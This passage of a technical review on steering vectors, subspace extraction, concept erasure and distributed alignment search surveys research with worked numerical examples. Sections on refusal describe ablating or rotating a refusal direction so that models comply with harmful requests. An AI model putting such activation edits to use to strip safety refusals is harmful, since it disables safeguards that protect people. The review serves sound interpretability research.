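| Prompt and an answer that shows it | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best source for a steering vector is text that requests the behaviour without giving an example of it. Ye and colleagues argue that the useful signal is in the model's state just before it acts. An answer written in an angry style can still contain some of this signal, because the model is preparing to continue in that style. When they took vectors based on prompts and answers and removed the direction found just before the answer, steering success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

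Those states also contain information about the question and the wording so far. To remove it, Ye and colleagues subtracted the activation produced by the same final question and unfinished answer without the earlier text that called for the behaviour. Compared with ordinary contrast pairs, this raised the success of difference-in-means vectors from 60.1 to 86.3 per cent in Gemma, from 34.8 to 54.6 in Llama and from 58.4 to 72.5 in Qwen.

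All these figures are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, so they overstate what one setting chosen in advance would achieve. But request-based vectors still beat answer-only ones when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions.

Braun and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference in performance among seven prompt formats, including some that stopped before the answer, even though some of the resulting vectors were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity as low as 0.07). Perhaps the vector's source matters less when the model chooses between two letters than when it writes a whole response. Braun and colleagues also used one layer and mostly one strength, so they could have missed an advantage that appears only at other layers or strengths.

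### Finding the cause of a failure

A steering vector can fail because the estimate is poor, because the layer or strength is wrong, or because no single direction represents the concept. The following tests help tell these causes apart.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few pairs | Recompute the vector from new random samples of pairs | The vectors differ in direction |
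| Biased pairs | Balance or reverse a suspected confound, such as text length | The vector changes direction or stops working |
| Wrong layer or position | Patch the whole state there from a contrasting input | The behaviour barely changes |
| Wrong strength | Steer each held-out input at several strengths | Inputs that fail at one strength succeed at another |
| Concept is not one-dimensional | Compare the best single vector with separate vectors for different groups of inputs | The separate vectors work much better on held-out inputs |

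The number of pairs is the easiest factor to check. Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 samples varied widely, while vectors computed from 200 to 500 had cosine similarities above 0.99. In Bas and Novak's example of a vegan persona, more data also allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

But a stable vector can still be wrong. Suppose half of the pairs differ by (3, 1) and the other half by (−3, 1). With enough data, the average settles at (0, 1), which leaves out most of the difference in both halves. Computing a separate vector for each half would fix this, provided the researcher can tell which half a new input belongs to. Otherwise, the next option is a subspace of higher rank.

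Another useful control is a vector trained by gradient descent to make the desired output more likely. Nwadike and colleagues included such vectors in their arithmetic experiment to tell whether failures came from badly constructed directions or from the limits of adding any vector at all. If the trained vector works on new inputs and the difference in means does not, the difference in means was a poor estimate of the direction. If both fail at every reasonable layer and strength, a better estimate of a single direction is unlikely to help.

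Adding a fixed vector can fail even when the concept lies along one line. Pham and colleagues point out that two groups can differ in their spread instead of their averages. For example, a coordinate might be near 0 in neutral text and +3 or −3 equally often in emotional text. The difference in means is then about zero, although the size of the coordinate distinguishes the two kinds of text. Making emotional text neutral requires adding 3 to some states and subtracting 3 from others, which projecting out the direction would do.

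## Using a subspace of several dimensions

A direction gives each activation a single coordinate, so it can capture a concept only if the concept's values fit on a line. The days of the week, for example, don't fit on one. Suppose a model places them evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day another 51.4 degrees around. Tuesday and Sunday then both have a first coordinate of 0.62, so that coordinate can't distinguish them. A slightly tilted line gives all seven days different coordinates, but in a scrambled order: Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

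Steering with one vector fails too. Adding (−0.38, 0.78) moves Monday to Tuesday, but adding the same vector to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), a point well outside the circle and slightly back toward Wednesday. Moving each day to the next requires a rotation, which changes both coordinates by amounts that depend on the starting day. Ablating one direction also fails, because projecting out the first axis leaves the second coordinate, which is different for every day.

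Features that don't form a circle can also need more than one direction. The average activations for k categories, such as parts of speech, can differ along as many as k − 1 independent directions. A model may also produce the same behaviour through different directions in different contexts, so removing one leaves the others working.

### The weekday circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of this kind in real models. They looked for irreducible features, which are sets of coordinates that no rotation can split into simpler parts. Latitude and longitude are reducible if they vary independently, and coordinates for dog breeds are reducible if only one is active at a time. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values.

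Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search for multidimensional features. SAE training penalises active latents, so an SAE tends to cover a circle with many latents pointing in slightly different directions, rather than build every point from the same two. They therefore grouped latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting shapes for irreducibility. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 Small, the circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Few other groups were interpretable, and it is unclear whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

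"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" uses prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether models use the circles in which they represent weekdays and months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have them without being able to do this task.

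They then fitted a plane to the activations at the starting day's token. Within the plane, they moved the activation to another day's point on the circle, and they replaced everything outside the plane with its average over the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer, and usually more than patching the top five principal components. The comparison with five components is not quite fair, because that patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, where information about the original day may have remained.

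The method used to find the plane also affected the results. In layer 8 of Mistral, a plane fitted directly to the prompts gave an average logit difference of −2.58, where negative values favour the new day, compared with −2.01 for the plane found through the SAE. With the same two planes in layer 6, the fitted one had almost no effect (0.03), while the SAE one still gave −2.32.

Most of the plane is empty, so the path of an edit also matters. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama 3.1 8B from one day to another in small steps. Probability jumped between non-neighbouring days when the steps followed a straight line through the inside of the circle, but moved through the days in order when the steps followed a curve fitted through the seven days' average activations.

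That smooth progression may come from steering at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, followed the same kind of curve at layer 2 and found that the output changed in steps, little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. Engels and colleagues had suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the activation toward Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. Concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, might behave differently.

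The model does not seem to do the arithmetic on the circle either. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The sum forms around layer 18 at the last token, but a circle for the answer appears there only in layers 22 to 25. Using subspaces trained on the model's output, they patched sums from prompts such as "6+8=" into questions about months. The model then gave the matching month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. These findings are compatible with the patching results of Engels and colleagues, who edited the starting day before the addition. The weekday plane is therefore a good unit for changing the starting day, but a poor one for studying how the model adds.

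### Extracting a subspace from contrast pairs

For most behaviours, nobody knows the shape of the representation in advance. The usual procedure extends the difference in means:

1. Subtract the two activations in each contrast pair and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix.
2. Extract k directions v₁, …, vₖ from the matrix.
3. To steer, add α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ to the activation. To ablate, project out the subspace that the directions span.

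The methods for the second step can give different results. In the earlier example of a stable but wrong steering vector, half of the pairs differed by (3, 1) and the other half by (−3, 1).

| Method | What it extracts | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Directions of greatest variation around the average difference | (1, 0) |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Directions in which the differences are largest, without subtracting the average | (1, 0), then (0, 1) |
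| k-means with k = 2 | The average difference within each of two clusters | (3, 1) and (−3, 1) |

PCA first discards the average difference, (0, 1). If every pair differed in the same way, PCA would describe only the noise. With k = 1, k-means gives the ordinary difference in means.

### How many dimensions does a behaviour need?

Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 study of refusal, define steering dimensionality as the smallest rank that gives reliable control. Let S_add(k) be the share of responses in which adding vectors from a rank-k subspace produces the behaviour, and S_abl(k) the share in which projecting out the subspace suppresses it. Only coherent responses count as successes. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if both scores rise, or at least don't fall, up to rank t and then level off:

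S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

Researchers tested ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 200 contrast pairs for each of two kinds of refusal. One kind comes from safety training, as when a model declines to write a text that bullies a child. The other comes from an instruction to refuse everything, including harmless questions about nuclear fusion.

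A single direction controlled safety refusal in both Qwen and Llama. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and projecting it out stopped them from refusing harmful ones. Higher ranks brought little gain. Of the three extraction methods, SVD and k-means worked in both models, but PCA worked only in Qwen. PCA may have failed in Llama because it discards the average difference, which the single-direction method uses.

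Instructed refusal was much harder to control. In Llama, the k-means scores largely levelled off after rank 3, but ablation still failed to stop the refusals. A plateau therefore shows only that adding more directions of this kind doesn't help, and the subspace may still be incomplete. In Qwen, ablation changed refusal but also damaged the text. Incoherent responses became more common at ranks 3 and 5, which lowered the score because they don't count as successes. The directions for safety refusal did little to suppress instructed refusal in either model.

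Wang and colleagues conclude that even five dimensions do not capture instructed refusal, but they showed this only for the subspaces they tried. They took activations from harmful and harmless prompts for safety refusal, whereas for instructed refusal they used the ends of written responses. Ye and colleagues found this second source much less effective for steering than a prompt that asks for the behaviour, so a better source might lower the apparent dimensionality of instructed refusal. Wang and colleagues also ablated only in the middle third of the layers, so the instruction in the prompt could still affect later layers.

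### Rotating within a plane

Adding a vector changes an activation's length as well as its direction. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) instead rotate the part of the activation that lies in a chosen plane and leave the rest alone. If p is the part of h in the plane, |p| is its length, and b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the plane, then turning it to an angle θ gives

h′ = h − p + |p|(b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

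For the earlier vector h = (2, 1, 3), let b₁ be the direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b₂ be (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The coordinates of h in this plane are 2 and −1, so |p| is 2.24. Setting θ to 0 degrees points p along d and gives (1.34, 1.79, 3). Setting θ to 90 degrees gives (−1.79, 1.34, 3), which has no component along d.

Projecting out d also removes that component, but gives (0.8, −0.6, 3). The projection leaves the coordinate along b₂ at −1, while the rotation changes it to 2.24. Vu and Nguyen describe addition and ablation as special cases of rotation, which is true only if the plane contains h and the activation's length is held fixed. Rotating to a set angle in a fixed plane overwrites whatever the original angle represented, such as the day in the weekday plane.

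To control refusal, Vu and Nguyen took b₁ from the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts, and the plane's other axis from the way this difference varies between layers. They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, rotating activations in steps of 10 degrees. As the angle increased, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing, though the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations with a positive coordinate along b₁, kept the text more coherent. Without this restriction, the two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text, which Vu and Nguyen attribute to other features that share the plane. Even with the restriction, Qwen2.5-3B did worse on general benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees.

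In five of the six models, rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal. This shows that not every rotation affects refusal, but it is a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random plane contains on average 2/4,096 of an activation's squared length, or about 2 per cent of its length, so rotating that part hardly changes the activation. A fairer comparison would use a random plane that contains as much of the activation as the refusal plane does.

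### How complete is a linear erasure?

Erasing a concept by ablation can require removing many dimensions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the repeated probing and projection used in the BERT study of grammatical number, can take many rounds. *LEACE* (2023) reports that using 20 rounds of INLP to remove 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT deleted 360 of 768 dimensions, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

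The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), needed only 17. It relies on a proof that linear probes are useless exactly when every category has the same average activation. More precisely, no linear probe can then achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function such as cross-entropy. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations:

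h′ = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the activations. The matrix W rescales the space so that they vary equally in every direction, Q projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, Q has rank 1.

In the earlier example comparing a probe with the difference in means, the two groups averaged (2, 0) and (0, 0), and the noise in the two coordinates had a correlation of 0.8. Projecting out the difference in means replaces the first coordinate with a constant. LEACE replaces it with 1 plus 0.8 times the second coordinate, which keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second can predict. Both edits make the group averages equal. With equal-sized groups, the mean squared change is 1.36 for LEACE and 2 for the best constant. In effect, LEACE edits along the difference in means by an amount that the probe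 determines.

The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, so a probe may still find traces of the concept in new data. The guarantee also covers only linear probes. In the previous section's example, one coordinate, x, was near 0 in neutral text and +3 or −3 equally often in emotional text. The averages are equal, so LEACE changes nothing. But two neurons in an MLP block can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and pass it to the rest of the model. A concept that no linear probe can read may therefore still affect behaviour.

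It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used LEACE to remove syntactic information from models trained for translation and semantic parsing, and concluded that most of the syntax these models used was linear. For other concepts, non-linear probes can often still detect the concept after linear erasure, and removing everything they can detect is much harder. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress the activation into a code that is independent of the concept, and another to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept's value. They prove that the erasure is complete if both the independence and the reconstruction are perfect, but training doesn't guarantee either. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*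 (2025), which used erasure to make features harder for networks to learn, found that all the quadratic erasers it tested could backfire, while LEACE was reliable.

Later layers can also rebuild a concept from other information. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent at every token position after one block. Immediately after the next block's attention, a linear probe explained 90.9 per cent of the variance in that measure, compared with 91.2 per cent without the erasure.

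One remedy is to erase the concept before every layer, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasures have changed. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing. In LLaMA-7B, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69. In Pythia-6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their overall frequency. Losing only part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than that, so the edit probably disrupted other things too.

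Conversely, making a concept unreadable may leave behaviour unchanged. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to recognise texts that Pythia-70M had memorised. They measured how much better the probes did at this task than at telling apart two paraphrases the model hadn't memorised. Projecting out the probe's direction at one layer cut this advantage from 0.643 to 0.161, but the typical probability of each memorised token fell by at most 11 per cent. Later layers partly recovered the signal, so recall may still depend on it.

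Tests of erasure also need newly trained probes. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) notes that if an edit only shrinks a coordinate, a new probe can compensate with larger weights. The model's later layers have fixed weights, so they may respond quite differently. A probe that is wrong 90 per cent of the time on a yes/no question is as informative as one that is right 90 per cent of the time, so accuracy far below chance isn't evidence of erasure. Rupa and Andy found that training a model to hide a concept could reverse a probe's answers.

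### Choosing the rank

Each added dimension may remove more of the concept or something else the model needs, and either can make the behaviour disappear. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, distinguished these effects by comparing each erasure with the same number of random projections. They removed three grammatical properties from BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. The table also includes mean projection, which projects out the differences between category averages.

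| Method | Dependency relation: erased / random | Fine part of speech: erased / random | Coarse part of speech: erased / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

BERT's accuracy was 94.1 per cent without any edit. INLP used 779 projections to remove dependency relations, the grammatical links between words. That is more projections than BERT has dimensions, and random projections reduced accuracy even more than INLP did, so the INLP result is weak evidence that BERT depends almost entirely on these relations. LEACE and mean projection used only 41 projections each, and their results suggest that BERT depends on them much less.

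Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also added the correct grammatical labels back after the erasure, which should restore performance if the edit removed only the property. For dependency relations, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent after LEACE but only to 87.1 per cent after INLP. Since 96.6 per cent is higher than the original accuracy, the labels evidently gave the model extra help, but they couldn't make up for everything INLP had deleted.

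A higher rank doesn't guarantee a more complete removal. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested ways of removing the information that reveals whether a statement is correct. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 32 rounds of INLP lowered a probe's AUC from 0.94 to 0.73. RLACE, which trains a projection against a probe that keeps adapting to it, removed only one direction and lowered the AUC to 0.48, about chance. So the quality of the directions can matter more than their number. Rank may matter more with non-linear probes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a concept became steadily harder to recover as its eraser kept fewer dimensions. However, this test doesn't measure how much other information is lost, so an eraser that kept no dimensions would also pass it.

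A sensible way to choose the subspace's rank is to raise it one step at a time. At each rank, the researcher measures the target behaviour, the coherence of the text and performance on unrelated tasks, all on held-out inputs, then repeats the measurements with random subspaces of the same rank. If the target behaviour has stopped changing while the other scores keep falling, the extra dimensions only do harm.

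No choice of rank helps if the concept is correlated in the data with something the model needs. He and colleagues studied this problem in embeddings of chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a chest tube. Suppose 80 per cent of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20 per cent of those without, and the average activations for the two diagnoses differ by 2 along some direction. Even if the embedding contains no separate information about tubes, the averages for patients with and without one differ by (0.8 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.2. An eraser that makes these averages equal also has to remove the difference between the diagnoses along that direction.

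If the embedding represents the tube separately, the eraser can instead keep some of the diagnosis, but it does so by leaving a reversed difference between patients with and without a tube who share a diagnosis, which a probe can read. He and colleagues proved that no edit can keep any linear signal of the diagnosis while making the tube unreadable to linear probes both overall and within each diagnosis. The same problem arises with truth and text probability in Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities. Adding negated statements before fitting the eraser reduces it.

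## Checking a learned subspace against the whole state

Most of the subspaces in the previous section were derived from the activations, using averages, principal components or probes. A researcher can also train a subspace on the model's output, so that patching it produces a chosen answer. This can find units that other methods miss. However, patching a trained subspace often changes the output more than patching the entire state that contains it, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the model and how much from the training.

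### Distributed alignment search

Early tests of causal abstraction, the comparison of a network with a simpler algorithm, assigned each of the algorithm's variables to its own group of neurons and searched through the possible groups by brute force. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, replaced this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a subspace by gradient descent:

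1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, a place in the network and a number of dimensions k.
2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if the variable had its value from the source.
3. Run the network on both inputs, rotate both activations with a matrix R, copy the first k coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back and let the later layers run.
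4. Adjust R to make the algorithm's answer more likely, without changing the network's own weights.

The edit is the subspace patch from the start of the report, h′ = h + PPᵀ(s − h), except that P is learned. The researcher still has to set k by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns k as well.

One of the paper's examples is a network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the pair (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the sum of the two units exceeds 1.8. The hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94) for the input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for (1, 1). If the network stores p separately, copying p from the second input into the first should change the output to "true". Copying only the first hidden unit gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum of 1.54 is too small. Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60,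 1.28), whose sum of 1.88 is large enough. The network therefore stores p separately, along a direction that combines both hidden units.

Geiger and colleagues also trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike in being matched or unmatched. In its first layer, DAS found subspaces that followed an algorithm with one variable per pair in 100 per cent of patches. Assigning the variables to groups of neurons reached at most 73 per cent, where guessing gives 50. (These are training scores from the best of three runs.)

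Even a perfect score does not show what the subspace represents. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second rotation then split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity, so BERT had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same test could not split the equality subspaces, which is better evidence that the small network represents equality itself.

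### Why DAS uses a linear map

Causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, which is a strong restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map is unrestricted, every network matches every algorithm for the task. Their proof assumes that there are countably many inputs, that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and has a state for every possible output, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that it solves the task. If no two inputs share a hidden state, a flexible enough map can in effect identify the input from the state, compute the algorithm's variable, and return whatever state gives the required answer, so the map performs the computation attributed to the network.

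The proof shows that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. But Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and tested them on held-out examples of the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The maps matched an IOI algorithm perfectly even when the models had random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. A linear map came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

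This is a good reason to prefer linear maps, but it doesn't prove that models store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues call the problem a dilemma because a linear map can miss real structure, while there is no principled way to decide how flexible a non-linear map may be. Linear maps can also fit accidental structure. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random networks, it did no better than chance in small ones, but its score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input.

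### How a patch can create its own effect

Makelov and colleagues describe how a linear patch can mislead even in a trained network. Their "interpretability illusion" combines two unrelated directions:

- Along the **disconnected** direction, the activation differs between the base and the source, but later layers ignore it.
- Along the **dormant** direction, the activation is about the same for both inputs, but later layers would respond if it changed.

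Patching either direction alone has no effect, because nothing downstream depends on the disconnected direction and the dormant direction has the same value on both inputs. But patching along their sum can change the output, because the difference along the disconnected direction then shifts the activation along the dormant one.

Their toy network turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which is x again. The first entry is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the first entry gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, and patching the second changes nothing. Patching along (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. This patch produces the source's output without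 changing the third entry, which normally carries the signal.

In GPT-2 Small, each MLP block's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction that carries the position of the repeated name in the IOI task. They looked at the last token in layer 8, after the S-inhibition heads have written this information and before the name movers read it. They searched the MLP block's neurons, which the original circuit study had not found important, and, separately, the residual stream after the block. The table gives the fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value, so a value above 100 per cent means the average preference switched to the wrong name.

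| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

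Patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased the logit difference in favor of the right name, while patching just one direction within it reduced that difference by almost half. Most of this reduction depended on a component of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero.

The MLP block may instead contain two signals about position that normally cancel, and the patch may separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely. They found directions with even stronger effects after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't require anything the block has learned. They also argue that almost any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream should contain such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all of these blocks held cancelling signals.

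They accept the residual-stream direction as faithful based on evidence other than its effect. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. They therefore recommend running DAS in the residual stream and checking the result against the surrounding mechanism. All earlier updates at a position must pass through the residual stream.

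They found the same pattern in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, patching along a DAS direction in an MLP block could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect vanished without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation had little effect. They also showed that such patches correspond closely to rank-one changes to an MLP block's output matrix, a common way of editing facts. This would explain why these edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

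### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Inputs and earlier layers determine how activations vary, and this variation can include dimensions that the next layer ignores. A direction can therefore be faithful even if it has a disconnected part and loses some of its effect when that part is removed.

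Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on the toy network. Makelov and colleagues treat its third entry, (0, 0, 1), as the obviously faithful direction. With output weights of (0, 2, 1), only the component (0, 0.4, 0.2) of this direction affects the output. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, patching with this shorter vector raises the output only to 1.8, so the faithful direction fails the test too.

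The calculation depends on not rescaling the vector. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling this one to that length restores the full output of 5. Rescaling does the same for the illusory direction, because both directions then have the same readable part. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect and the faithful one only 20 per cent. Either way, the test can't identify the faithful direction in this network, so the objection stands. However, the toy network has only one output, and the test is more informative for an MLP block that writes to 768 dimensions.

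Their other objections concern the experiments:

- **The metric.** The MLP direction switched only 4.2 per cent of answers, in a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find anything. A fall in the logit difference can also look large when little has changed. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.
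- **The evidence from activations.** Makelov and colleagues also compared how widely activations spread along the two parts of the direction. Wu and colleagues object that such correlations can't establish what causes the output.
- **The factual recall test.** Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. The implied algorithm is just "return the source's answer", which many directions could satisfy, and the result would probably not carry over to other facts.

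Wu and colleagues then repeated the IOI search, scoring how often the patched model gave the algorithm's answer. A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached about 70 per cent, one in the attention block's output 48 per cent, and one in the MLP activation 4 per cent. No single head in the layer scored above zero, and the two heads the original study had identified there reached less than 20 per cent together. Wu and colleagues conclude that the position signal comes mainly from attention and is spread over many heads.

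Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall test is convincing. Their criticism of the metric is weaker, because in a circuit with many contributors, one component can matter without changing the answer by itself. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with an effect of about 50 per cent each would together switch the answer. Both sides agree that the MLP block contributes little to this task in the unedited model. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of the effect as evidence of "latent causal structure", meaning something the network could do if its state were different. Such structure is reasonable to study, but it doesn't show how the network normally identifies the indirect object.

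### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7 against 123.6 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain when this happens. Let Δ = s − h be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference, which gives its rise per unit step in each coordinate. To first order (that is, treating the rest of the model as linear over the range of the patch), the effects are

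whole state: w·Δ

one direction d: (w·d)(d·Δ)

If one splits the space into perpendicular directions, their separate effects add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others moves the output the opposite way.

In their two-dimensional example, the input changes only the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), and the output depends equally on both, so w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching along the first axis. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and w, at (0.92, 0.38). Patching along it moves the state by (0.854, 0.354), an effect of about 1.207. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves the state by (0.146, −0.354), an effect of about −0.207. The best direction gains its extra 0.207 by moving the second coordinate, which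 the input doesn't change.

If the output depends only on the second coordinate, so that w = (0, 1), patching the whole state has no effect. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w still changes the output by 0.5, and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.5. This is another case of the illusion, in which the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

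For a single pair of inputs, the largest possible effect is

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

where |w| and |Δ| are lengths. It exceeds the effect of the whole state unless w and Δ point the same way. If the angle between them is θ and below 90 degrees, it is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times as large. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle at the readout, the last block's output at the last token, in tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a ratio of about 3.3. The angle predicted the largest effect they could find to within a median of 2 to 6 per cent, depending on the model, before they had trained any direction.

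### Changing only the training objective

The training objective determines which of the effects possible in the network DAS finds. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, so a patch can lower the loss by making the model more confident in that answer than it would be on the source input itself.

The readout is a good place to test this because patching the whole state there has exactly the total effect of changing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the readout in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times the total, depending on the model. When they started from the same random directions but minimised the squared difference from each pair's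 total effect, the trained direction's effect was typically within about 3 per cent of the total.

In six agreement tasks, the original pairs changed both the subject's number and the noun, so the patches could have transferred some property of the noun other than its number. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases.

Inside the network, a site (one layer and one region of the sentence) usually carries only part of the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured the effect of patching the whole state at every site they tested in six smaller models. DAS trained with cross-entropy produced a significantly larger effect than the whole-state patch at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input reaches. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 times the total effect. DAS trained with a squared error also overshot when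 the target was the total effect, because a single site was being trained to reproduce the effect of the whole network. When they used the whole-state effect at each site as the target instead, DAS came close to it.

That last result is partly built in, because DAS trains the direction to produce that effect. Many different directions can have the same effect, so matching the target doesn't show that DAS has found the right one. Untrained directions can also exceed the effect of the whole state. Outside the IOI task, the difference in means and the average gradient had 0.88 and 0.93 times the effect of the whole state, summed over sites, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect.

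Much of the excess inside the network arises through attention. Later positions can give the patched state attention that they would not give the source state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the summed excess fell by 58 per cent, but whole-state patching kept 90 per cent of its effect.

### What the benchmarks measure

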